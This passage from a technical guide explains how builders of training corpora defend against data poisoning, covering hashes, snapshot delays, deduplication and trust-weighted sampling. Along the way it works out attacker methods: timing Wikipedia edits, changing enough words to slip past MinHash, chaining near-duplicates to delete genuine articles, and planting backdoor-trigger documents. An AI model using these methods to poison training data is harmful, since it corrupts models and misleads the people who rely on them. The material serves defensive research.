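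The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds, since nobody could realistically edit every article on Wikipedia. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned articles in a snapshot would take about 3,800 timed edits. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and run more predictably. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher success rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

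### Recording a hash at the time of review

A dataset publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its URL. The downloading program hashes each file it receives and discards it if the two hashes differ, so someone who buys the domain cannot get a different image into the dataset.

However, websites often resize, crop or recompress their images for ordinary reasons, and any such change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Nearly all the discarded images would probably have been harmless, since the search for hijacked domains in this dataset found only the speculator.

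Images that look similar have similar perceptual hashes, so checking those hashes instead would keep most of these images. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check protects mainly against accidental changes.

A builder with enough storage can avoid the loss by downloading each file once, reviewing it, and training on the stored copy. The PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, the most popular image downloader, implies an average of about 130 kilobytes per original image. At that size, LAION-400M would need about 53 terabytes, compared with 12 terabytes at the downloader's default settings. Those settings shrink and recompress every image, so the saved files no longer match the published hashes, but the program has an option to keep the originals.

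Storing the raw bytes is worthwhile for text as well, because a reviewer and an extractor can get different text from the same file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested PDFs whose visible text differs from the text that software extracts. Many PDF readers and language-model services were vulnerable, and the defences it examined were fairly lightweight but incomplete. A hash cannot detect this mismatch because the file never changes. Reviewers should read the extracted text, and the team should keep the original file so that it can re-extract the text after fixing the extractor.

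A matching hash, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the file was clean to begin with. If COYO-700M's publisher had downloaded every image again on release day to compute hashes, the hashes would have matched whatever the new owners of the expired domains were serving. The publisher therefore has to compute each hash from the same bytes it reviewed. A publisher who adds hashes to an old dataset needs the original files, or at least copies from before the domains changed hands.

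A general web crawl often has no reviewed version to start from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, suggests looking for agreement between sources instead, for example by accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. This forces an attacker to control more sites, but it also excludes material published on only one site. In practice, a builder's own first download becomes the reference copy. Its hash lets the builder detect later tampering, but finding poison that was already in the download requires other methods.

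### Giving editors time to undo an edit

The simplest way to make frontrunning harder is to copy articles in a random order. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker can't predict when it will reach an article, the bad edit has to survive most of the day to be sure of inclusion. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours, so random ordering would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This estimate assumes the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore the edit each time an editor removes it.

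Holding the snapshot back gives better protection. The publisher copies every article, waits, applies any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime, and then releases the data. The publisher must leave out corrections from everyone else, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. On English Wikipedia, about 50% of the bad edits that are eventually reverted are reverted within five minutes, and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the number of these edits left in the snapshot to a fifth.

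Other wikis may need a longer delay. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted about 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's wikis and years. Editors or bots undid 55% within two days, 62% within a week and 70% within 30 days, while 13% lasted more than a year. These figures include honest mistakes and routine clean-up by bots, so they don't show how long vandalism lasts, but they suggest that a one-day delay would work less well on many wikis than on English Wikipedia.

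A builder can add a delay without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one, because Wikimedia also publishes the full edit history of each wiki. The builder can take the version of each article that was current 30 days before the export, or an earlier version if a trusted editor has since reverted that one. The text will be a month out of date and the download much larger. Very subtle edits and edits to articles that nobody watches will still get through.

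### What to record for each document

Later steps in the pipeline need information that is easy to save during the crawl and hard to recover afterwards. The record for each document should contain at least the following:

| Field | Later use |
|---|---|
| Full web address, including any redirects | Grouping documents by site when setting trust weights, matching pages between crawls, and finding everything from a source that turns out to be bad |
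| Retrieval time | Finding the documents collected while a site was under an attacker's control |
| SHA-256 hash of the raw bytes | Removing exact duplicates, checking files before training, and signing the finished dataset |
| Domain registration date | Spotting domains that have changed hands, and giving new domains less trust |
| Extractor name, version and settings | Repeating the extraction, and making a fair comparison between two crawls |
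| Whether the page accepts public posts, and whether posting needs an account | Filtering comments separately, and setting trust weights |

The record takes little space to store. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 9.7 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would fill about 310 gigabytes. The builder only has to look up the registration date once per domain. A recent date doesn't prove that the owner has changed, because an owner who forgets to renew may register the same name again. Carlini and colleagues found two such cases in Conceptual Captions 3M.

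The retrieval time and the raw bytes are also useful when an attack is discovered after training. Suppose a website's owner reports that an intruder controlled the site from 3 to 9 May. A builder who has the record can find the pages collected that week and read what the crawler received. Without it, the builder would have to remove the whole site or guess which pages were affected.

### Separating comments and comparing crawls

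An attacker who posts a comment on someone else's website doesn't need to buy a domain or time an edit. Graf and colleagues measured how often such comments reach a corpus. They proposed two further defenses in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* but did not test either.

Comment-aware extraction treats a page's main text and its comments differently. The builder can then filter the comments separately, for example by rejecting very recent ones, instead of dropping them all. This way, a good article doesn't help the comments around it pass. The builder will need new rules, because a filter designed for whole pages would reject most comments for being short. False comments may still pass if they are well written.

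In the survey by Graf and colleagues, 79% of the pages that accepted comments without an account used WordPress, so a builder who wants to start small can begin there. Another 13% used generic forms, which are harder for an extractor to recognise.

The other measure compares copies of the same page from successive crawls and flags pages with new comments. The builder should run the same version of the extractor on both copies, since otherwise some of the differences will come from the software. The builder can hold back new comments until a later crawl shows they are still there, which gives moderators time to delete them. This doesn't help on an abandoned blog, where nobody deletes planted comments.

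The same comparison can reveal a domain that has changed owners, but a change in content alone is a poor warning sign. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million of LAION-400M's images, or 43%, had changed noticeably within five months of the dataset's release. Their search for hijacked domains worked because it also required a change of owner. A builder can apply the same rule to text by treating a page as a new source if most of its content has changed and the domain was registered after the previous crawl. An attacker who has owned the domain all along will not trigger this rule.

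### What publishers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. COYO-700M provides only perceptual hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

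Carlini and colleagues added support for SHA-256 checks to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they logged, but checking is still optional. According to PyPI, the program by default computes a hash of each file it receives without comparing it with the published one. The documentation's example uses MD5, an older hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. Someone who supplied the original image could prepare a harmless version and a poisoned version in advance and swap them later, so SHA-256 is the better choice where the dataset offers it.

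Peer reviewers criticised the paper because split-view poisoning works only when standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that practically every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Multimodal C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC also came out without hashes after the paper appeared. The team acknowledged that publishers have a reason to leave hashes out, since a strict check can discard most of a dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional for this reason.

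In May 2025, the NSA and its partners still described both attacks as viable threats. They advise publishers to attach a hash to every item, and to download the items on their own lists again from time to time and remove or review any that have changed. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

Wikimedia has also changed its snapshots, though apparently not for security. In January 2026 it ended the mid-month snapshots and introduced a new export system, which it described as more stable (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has 12 snapshots a year to target instead of 24. Neither that source nor *Wikimedia Downloads*, the public download page, mentions a random order or a delay for review.

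The new exports begin on the 1st of each month, and the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours in a test run, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. The exports read from a stored table of page content, so the article-by-article predictions of Carlini and colleagues may not work on them. But an engineer said during the changeover that there was no plan to remove the old system's "pages-articles" export, a common starting point for text corpora. Builders who use that file should assume an attacker can still time an edit to appear in it.

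## Removing duplicate and near-duplicate documents

Even a carefully collected crawl contains many copies of the same text because crawlers revisit pages, websites mirror one another, and online shops generate thousands of pages from one template. Dataset builders remove the extra copies mainly because training on them wastes computing time and tends to make the model worse. Deduplication also blocks an attacker's easiest method, publishing the same poisoned page on many sites. How well it stops other attacks depends on what the software counts as a copy.

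### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. The builder should hash the extracted text, not just the raw file, because two sites that carry the same article under different menus serve different files. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes hashing the extracted text of web pages with MD5, which left 97 billion documents. *Olmo 3* reports removing exact copies within each of 104 Common Crawl snapshots and then across all of them. This cut 38.8 billion documents to 12.7 billion, so about two thirds of the pages that had passed the earlier rules were exact copies of others.

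Exact hashing misses any copy that differs even slightly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. The software joins the whole corpus into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted entries are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, so the two that start with "ana" are next to each other. Repeated passages in a corpus also end up next to each other, so the software only has to compare neighbours in the list. Where two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, it deletes the passage from one of the documents. The list takes up 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a corpus of a trillion tokens.

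Repeated passages of this length made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, although the builders of both had already removed some duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Substring removal misses a copy in which small changes break up every long passage, and it leaves most of a document in place even when it finds a match. To remove whole near-duplicates, most builders use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. It treats each document as a set of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The overlap between two sets A and B is their Jaccard similarity,

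s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of n-grams the documents share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together. If two documents have 100 n-grams each and share 80, the union contains 120 and s is 0.67.

Nobody can calculate this for every pair in a large corpus, since 10 billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash reaches an approximate answer in four steps:

1. The software applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The function in effect puts all n-grams in a random order, so any n-gram in the union of A and B is equally likely to come first. The two documents get the same smallest value when that first n-gram is one they share, and the chance of this is s.
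2. It repeats this with many different hash functions, which gives each document a list of values called a signature.
3. It splits the signature into b bands of r values each. The chance that two documents agree on all r values in a given band is s^r, so the chance that they differ somewhere in that band is 1 − s^r.
4. It treats two documents as duplicates if they agree completely on at least one band. They differ in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.

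The chance of a match is therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The software sorts documents by the contents of each band and groups those that match, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 5-grams and 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 bands of 8. For a pair with s = 0.75, the chance of agreeing on a given band is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so the chance of a match is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or 77%. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which requires 9,000 hash functions but separates similar documents from dissimilar ones more sharply.

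| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

The last step groups matching documents into clusters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that if document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C did not match each other. FineWeb's builders kept one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

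An attacker can work out how much to change. In a long text, one altered word destroys five 5-grams and creates five new ones. If two versions differ in a fraction m of their words, and the changes are spread out, then

s ≈ (1 − 5m) / (1 + 5m)

Changing one word in 35 lowers s to 0.75, and changing one in 15 lowers it to 0.5. At 0.5, FineWeb's settings would match the pair only 5% of the time.

That 5% applies to a single pair, but an attacker with 250 versions of one text has to avoid matches among all of them. At s = 0.5, each version would match about 13 of the others on average, so clustering could remove a large part of the set. At s = 0.3, the average falls to about 0.2, and at least three quarters of the versions would remain. Two versions have s = 0.3 when they differ in about one word in nine, and a language model can easily change that many words when rewriting a text.

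### Matching documents by meaning

Embedding-based deduplication can recognise a rewritten text even when it shares few phrases with the original. A pretrained model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings. The builder then removes documents whose embeddings are very close to another document's. SemDeDup, an early version of this method, first sorts the documents into broad groups so that it only has to search within each group, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

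This should catch an attacker who uses a language model to rephrase one page hundreds of times. It would probably do less against the poisoned changelogs and forum answers of Hu and colleagues, which cover many topics in many styles and share only a trigger and a command. The method can also delete independently written documents that MinHash would mostly keep. If fifty newspapers report independently on one earthquake, their articles will be similar, and a strict setting would delete most of them, including those that correct an error in the first.

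### What happens to poisoned documents

Suppose an attacker publishes one poisoned page at 10,000 addresses. If the extracted texts are identical, exact hashing across the whole corpus removes all but one. If the page has 600 words and each site adds its own 20-word footer, the hashes differ, but any two copies share 596 of about 636 different 5-grams. Their similarity is 0.94, and deduplication with FineWeb's settings would miss such a pair about three times in a million. Either way, the attacker is left with one document, far fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments.

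MinHash cannot match the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because they share no 5-grams and s is therefore 0. Each document has a different opening and different gibberish. They all contain the same one-word trigger, but every 5-gram that includes it also includes four neighbouring words, and those almost never match.

A longer trigger would hardly change this. If it were a fixed phrase of five words, two documents with 750 5-grams each would share exactly one, giving

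s = 1 / (750 + 750 − 1) ≈ 0.0007

The chance of a match would be less than 1 in 10²⁴, and all 250 documents would remain in the corpus. If the original text is also in the corpus, substring removal might delete the borrowed opening, which can be up to roughly 250 tokens long. It would leave the harmful trigger and gibberish.

Comments on other people's pages get through for a similar reason. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their test of planted comments, it did not change how many survived. The comments averaged 37.5 words, and two 800-word pages that share only a comment of this length have a similarity of about 0.02. MinHash is therefore unlikely to catch even an attacker who posts the same comment everywhere. Substring removal is more likely to work. It usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, so it would delete longer identical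 comments and miss shorter ones. Graf and colleagues did not report testing substring removal.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested duplicate removal against two attacks, though on a database that an assistant searches while answering rather than on training data. The defence kept only one copy of any images with identical SHA-256 hashes. This greatly weakened the attack that used several copies of the same image for each question. The other attack used a newly generated image for each entry and worked exactly as well as before.

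At least one project, Poison Fountain, already generates new poisoned material automatically for every request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and found that 98.0% were unique. They also ran the code samples through a rebuilt version of the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, although two thirds of the samples in a hand-checked subset contained errors.

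### How much altered copies add to memorisation

Removing copies matters because models are much more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly. Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and had each write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model produced were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages.

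*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation. But it suggested that any method fast enough for a huge corpus will miss some duplicates. Later work found that these missed copies can have a substantial effect.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted a 100-token passage and nine altered versions of it into a collection of books. They continued training four small language models on the books, then measured how clearly each model's predictions showed that it had seen the original passage. They repeated the test with exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

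| Change to the 100-token passage | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The team calls this mosaic memory, because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. It depends mainly on shared wording rather than shared meaning, so paraphrases contribute less. The GPT-4o paraphrases kept an average of 29 of the original's 4-token sequences, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.2. MinHash almost always misses duplicates with similarity that low.

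An attacker who wants a model to memorise a particular text, and who alters the copies to avoid deduplication, therefore gets less memorisation from each copy. By these figures, 250 copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced would have roughly the effect of 150 to 160 exact copies, and 250 GPT-4o paraphrases the effect of about 85. Shilov and colleagues point out that someone could use mosaic memory to plant misinformation, but they did not test this, and a model that memorises a false claim won't necessarily state it as fact in other contexts. An attacker planting a backdoor may not lose any effectiveness by varying the text, since the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used already had different wording.

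Small changes can also get copies past substring removal. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes earlier experiments that replaced 4 tokens in each 100-token copy of a passage. When the changes were evenly spaced, two copies no longer shared a run of 50 tokens, but the model still memorised the passage almost as well as from exact copies.

Such copies also occur naturally in large numbers. The 2026 study examined passages that appear word for word about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. Each passage also had about 4,000 copies with 14 or fewer edits. Many French communes, for example, have Wikipedia articles that follow one template, with only the name and a few details changed. An attacker's altered copies would be hard to pick out among so many harmless ones.

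A builder can also look for suspicious phrases instead of documents that match each other. Cui and colleagues counted how often every sequence of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurred in a dataset and used a language model to measure how surprising each one was. Random strings and sentences built from a template stood out because they were frequent and unexpected. Invented facts in ordinary prose looked like the rest of the data, so removing them would have discarded much of it. The team designed this filter to show how someone might remove hidden copyright markers, but it could also help find a long, unusual trigger phrase repeated across hundreds of unrelated documents.

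### Articles republished on many sites

Deduplication should help most against networks that publish the same articles on many websites. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, for example, spreads its articles across many domains in dozens of languages. A crawler treats each domain as a separate source.

Ordinary news agencies create the same pattern, and a weak deduplication method can easily miss it. The team that built RealNews compared only the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues later found that 13.6% of its articles were near-duplicates, compared with 3.0% of the documents in C4. In another news dataset, two copies of a story were identical except that one began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". RealNews's check would have missed a copy with a changed opening like this.

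MinHash works better, but its success depends on the length of the article and on how well the extractor removes menus and footers. If each site adds about 35 unique 5-grams, two copies of a 400-word article have a similarity of 0.85 and match 98.8% of the time, while two copies of a 150-word article have a similarity of 0.68 and match only 46% of the time. With a hundred sites, most copies of the short article would still end up in one cluster because each would match dozens of others, but with only two or three sites, more than one copy might survive.

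Deduplication that matches word sequences misses translations, because an article in French shares almost no word sequences with the same article in Polish. A network that publishes in 40 languages can therefore keep up to 40 copies of each article in the corpus unless the builder compares articles using cross-lingual embeddings. Deduplication also keeps one copy of each distinct article, so a network that publishes thousands of different articles still has thousands in the corpus.

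### How widely and how strictly to search

A builder can look for duplicates across the whole corpus or only within each part of it. Searching the whole corpus gave poor results for FineWeb, although it seems the obvious choice for security. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of the remaining data did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

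To find out why, the team trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on what they had removed from it. The removed text was better, and the remaining 10% contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, since good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls. When the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got a clearly better model. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing enormous clusters of duplicates, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

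Deduplicating each snapshot separately helps an attacker whose page stays online. If all 96 snapshots captured the page, it could appear 96 times in the corpus, so an attacker who posted only three such pages could supply 288 poisoned documents. These repeats may work less well than 288 different texts. A reasonable compromise is to remove exact and near copies within each snapshot, then limit how many documents from each cluster of copies the combined corpus may contain.

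Builders often divide a corpus simply because one search over all of it needs too much memory. The global search for SlimPajama, a corpus far smaller than FineWeb, used 64 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory at its peak (*SlimPajama-DC*, 2023). For *Olmo 3*, the builders split 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each. If the split is random and a page has 10,000 slightly different copies, one will remain in each part, or 32 in total. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that deduplicating in separate parts leaves a large portion of the duplicates, though those left in its own dataset did not seem to make the trained model worse. Sorting documents by subject or website before splitting them should put more copies in the same part.

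A lower similarity threshold catches more altered copies but deletes more pages that merely share a template or a long quotation. The length of the n-grams matters as much as the threshold. SlimPajama's builders removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, measured on 13-grams. An attacker can get below that by changing about one word in 117, but with 5-grams would have to change about one in 45. A builder worried about altered copies should therefore prefer short n-grams and test the setting on deliberately altered pages from the corpus.

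Some repetition is useful. Text that people copy often, such as a well-known speech or a standard software licence, may deserve more weight than a page nobody has quoted. Lee and colleagues warn that deleting repeated passages can remove the line that credits a source but leave the source's text. They also note that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, require a model to memorise.

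One way to restore useful repetition is to keep one document per cluster and record how many copies it had. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives documents from larger clusters more weight in training, but limits the weight of very large clusters because those are usually spam or boilerplate. This weighting also gives an attacker who publishes many copies back some of the advantage that deduplication removed. A builder can reduce the risk by counting the independent websites that carry a text instead of the pages, although an attacker with enough domains can raise that count too.

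Deduplication can increase the share of poison in a corpus. Deduplication for *Olmo 3* kept only a quarter of the web documents. If an attacker's documents are all different and none are removed, their share of the corpus quadruples. This helps attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data rather than on the number of poisoned documents.

### Which copy to keep

Dataset builders often give little thought to which copy they keep. FineWeb's builders kept one at random, and *Olmo 3* describes the choice among exact copies as arbitrary. Choosing among exact copies doesn't affect the text, but it does affect the record of where the text came from. With near-duplicates, the choice can determine whether the corpus contains the original or a poisoned version.

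An attacker could copy a 1,000-word encyclopedia article, replace one 20-word sentence with a false one and publish the result. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.95, so MinHash will almost certainly treat them as duplicates. If the builder keeps one at random, the false version replaces the original half the time. If the attacker publishes 99 copies, each slightly different so that exact hashing doesn't remove them, the original survives only 1% of the time. Without deduplication, the training data would also include the correct sentence.

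Keeping the newest copy makes the attack even easier. The pipeline described in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) does this, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 were kept. The rule makes sense for an up-to-date corpus, because the newest copy of a page is often a corrected one. But it also lets an attacker replace the original by publishing a single altered copy later.

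Keeping the earliest copy is much safer, as long as the builder uses the date a crawler first retrieved the page. An attacker can put a false date on a page but cannot add the page to a crawl that has already finished. This rule fails when the crawler finds the altered copy first, which can easily happen with a news story that other sites republish within minutes. It also keeps old errors that the original site has since corrected. A builder can avoid that by using the earliest date to choose the website and then taking the latest version from that site, if its domain has not changed hands. A builder who has trust scores for sources should keep the copy from the most trusted source and use the date only to break ties.

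When two documents share a passage, the software should likewise delete it from the less trusted one. If it instead deletes the passage from whichever document comes second in the list, someone who quotes a good article at length may cause a gap in the original.

### Using deduplication to remove good documents

Whether deduplication keeps one person's document depends on what other people have published. An attacker can exploit this, for example by replacing an original with an altered copy.

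*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this dependence to find out whether a particular image was in a training set. The attacker plants a copy of the image with a wrong label. If the original is in the set, the software deletes both as duplicates, and the model shows no sign of having learned the wrong label. With one planted copy, the attack correctly identified 98.0% of the images that were in the set and wrongly identified 0.01% of those that weren't.

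The attack was weaker when the software kept one copy from each group of exact duplicates, because the planted copy was kept half the time. For near-duplicates, the team therefore made eight altered images, each similar to the original but not to the others. The software kept most of them if the original was absent, but if it was present, the software grouped them all with it and kept only one image. This raised the attack's success rate to 90.4%.

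The team wanted to uncover private information, but the same steps would work for an attacker who wanted to delete documents. If the rule deletes every member of a duplicate group, an attacker can remove a document from the corpus by publishing a single copy of it, so a builder should never use that rule on public web data. If the rule instead keeps one member at random, planting eight near-copies would leave the original with a one-in-nine chance of surviving.

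An attacker could also exploit clustering. Because A and C can join the same cluster through B, an attacker could link two unrelated articles with a chain of pages that gradually turns one into the other. If each page replaces about 8% of the previous page's text, neighbouring pages have a similarity of 0.85. Around 12 planted pages would complete the chain, and FineWeb's settings would have about an 85% chance of matching every link. The builder would then keep one document from the cluster and discard the rest, including at least one of the two articles. Checking the exact similarity of each matching pair would not help, because the pages in each pair really are near-duplicates. The builder has to compare each document with the one that will be kept, and delete it only if those two are similar.

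Exact hashing is harder to abuse. Attackers can exploit MD5's weakness only if they write both of the matching texts, so they can't use it to delete someone else's page. Many faster hash functions were not designed to resist attack, so a builder who uses one should compare the texts themselves before deleting anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, since leaving duplicates in creates far greater privacy risks than removing them. They also found that small random changes to the similarity threshold would not stop their attack. A more useful precaution against malicious deletion is to keep a record of every cluster, with the address and retrieval time of each deleted document and why the software kept the document it did. If the kept document later turns out to be poisoned, the builder can look up the deleted copies, find the original and put it back.

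## Sampling sources according to how far they are trusted

After deduplication, trust-weighted sampling sets how often each remaining document appears in training, based on how hard its source is to tamper with. A document with a weight of 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a pass through the data, and one with a weight of 4 appears four times. A low weight removes most of the poison that got through the earlier steps, without anyone having to identify it.

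### Trust and quality

Dataset builders already weight their sources, but mostly by quality, meaning how useful the text is for training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its builders trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source, compared the models on simple benchmarks, and then set the weights partly by judgement. They repeated openly licensed pages from Common Crawl six times and used only a quarter of the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a collection of scanned natural history literature.

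A builder who cared only about trust would do nearly the opposite, because an outsider can easily publish a web page under an open licence but can hardly change a book printed a century ago. The larger of the two training sets built from this corpus runs through the whole mix twice, so a poisoned web page in it would appear 12 times.

Other builders use small test models to find good weights before the expensive training run. *Topic Over Source* (2025) lists several such methods, including DoReMi, DOGE and RegMix. These methods are unlikely to detect a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor performs normally until someone uses the trigger.

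The simplest policy is to weight every source by its size. *OPEN-1B* (2026) did this with about 450 billion tokens and trained on 400 billion of them, so it used no document twice. This policy gives trustworthy sources no extra weight, but it avoids repeating poisoned documents. The order of the training data depends only on a recorded random seed, so an auditor can work out exactly which documents the model was trained on.

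When a builder weights sources by both quality and trust, using the lower of the two weights is safer than multiplying them. The example in *Olmo 3* uses the pages with the highest quality scores seven times. If a well-written page with open comments had a trust weight of 0.1, multiplying would still give it 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, which cancels most of the protection. With the lower weight, higher quality increases how often a source is used in training, but only up to the limit set by trust.

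### Choosing a weight

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that let people post without an account, or flagging those pages for review. They did not test this or propose a specific weight. The weights below only illustrate how a builder might combine several signals.

| What the builder finds | Trust weight |
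|---|---|
| Anyone can post without an account, and posts appear at once | 0.1 |
| Posting needs an account, and moderators remove bad posts later | 0.5 |
| Staff approve all outside text before it appears | 1 |
| The domain has changed hands since the last crawl | 0.1, until the new content has lasted several crawls |
| Someone first registered the domain less than a year ago | 0.3 |
| A crawler stored the page before the known poisoning campaigns began, and none of the rows above gives a lower weight | up to 4 |

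If several rows apply, the builder should use the lowest weight, since an attacker needs only one weakness. Multiplying the weights would often count the same weakness twice. For example, a domain that has just changed owners may also have a recent registration date.

Domain age is a limited signal of trustworthiness. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scored 2,672 websites with known credibility problems, such as fabricated news. The median age was 14 years among sites whose registration date could be found. Of all the sites scored, 56 were among the 10,000 most popular on the web. Giving new domains a low weight would therefore miss most established propaganda sites, but it still helps against an attacker who registers hundreds of domains for one campaign.

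The CRED-1 score depends mostly on the type of site, and domain age counts for only 5%. A builder can use it to identify sites that publish false stories, but it does not measure how easily a stranger could add text to an honest site, for example through a respected newspaper's open comment section. RAND's *Data Provenance* suggests scoring sources on signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, which have the same limitation.

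The date of a page helps a builder decide how far to trust it, because poisoning campaigns have starting points. Poison Fountain and r/poisonai both began in January 2026, so a page that Common Crawl stored in 2024 cannot contain their material. The builder should use the crawl date, not the date printed on the page. Old pages can still contain poison from undiscovered campaigns, and giving all recent text a low weight would leave the model unable to answer questions about recent events.

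A more systematic approach starts from the attacker's costs. For each source, the attacker gets

expected exposures per dollar = inclusion probability × weight / cost of one attempt

and will go wherever this is highest. The builder leaves no easy target by making it equal everywhere, which means setting each weight in proportion to the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

For example, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, about 4% of comments posted through open forms would reach the corpus. Suppose an edit takes ten times as much effort as a comment, because the attacker needs accounts that editors haven't blocked. Ignoring later filters, the ratio of Wikipedia's weight to that of pages with open comments should be (10/0.065) / (1/0.04), or about 6. If pages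 with open comments have a weight of 0.1, Wikipedia should have about 0.6, although many builders repeat it in their training data. A builder who uses article versions at least 30 days old lowers the attacker's chance of success and can justify a higher weight.

### What a low weight costs the attacker

With an inclusion probability of 0.13% and a weight of 1, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts for 250 expected documents. If the builder gives pages with open comments a weight of 0.1, the attacker needs ten times as many:

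250 / (0.0013 × 0.1) ≈ 1.9 million attempts

For an attacker who first searches Common Crawl's archive for open comment forms, the number rises from about 6,300 comments to 63,000.

Keeping only a tenth of the pages with comments discards about 3% of an English crawl, since Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. The loss may matter more than its size suggests, because pages with active discussions contain advice and informal language that is hard to find elsewhere.

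The builder should draw the one-tenth sample once and reuse it in every pass. If a training run makes four passes and draws a new tenth each time, about 34% of the documents will appear at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). An attacker with 2,500 documents in the corpus would then get about 860 of them into training instead of 250. To keep the sample the same, the builder can hash each web address together with a secret key and keep the tenth of documents with the lowest hashes. Because the key is secret, an attacker can't search for addresses that the builder will keep.

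### Limiting how much one domain can supply

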